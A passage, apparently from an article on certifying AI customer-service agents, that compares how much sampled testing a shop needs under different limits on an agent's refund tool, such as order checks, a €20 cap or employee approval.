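| Recent order, and at most €20 | 1,000 | €20 | 15 | 200 |
| Agent prepares the refund, employee pays | 0 | None by the agent alone | Not applicable | 0 |

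The first restriction reduces the sample tenfold and has almost no downside, since a customer without a recent order isn't entitled to a refund anyway. The 20-euro limit is less worthwhile for the large shop. If 150 of the day's 200 refunds are above it, employees spend seven and a half hours a day on them, while the shop only avoids sampling another 400 conversations once a quarter. It may still want the limit as protection against organised attacks, because each successful attack would then bring in less money.

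A shop with 100 conversations a day has about two refunds a day, which an employee can approve in six minutes. It has no reason to give its agent the refund tool, and without the tool it needs no evidence about wrongful refunds. It still has to test what the agent tells customers and confirm that the agent can look up only the customer's own order. CompliancePoint notes that AIUC-1 also applies fewer controls to an agent with limited access to data, at least when the agent serves employees rather than customers.

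In the third design, 200 clean conversations would be enough, the same number as in the engineers' original suite, if they were drawn at random from the 1,000 daily conversations in which the agent can pay.
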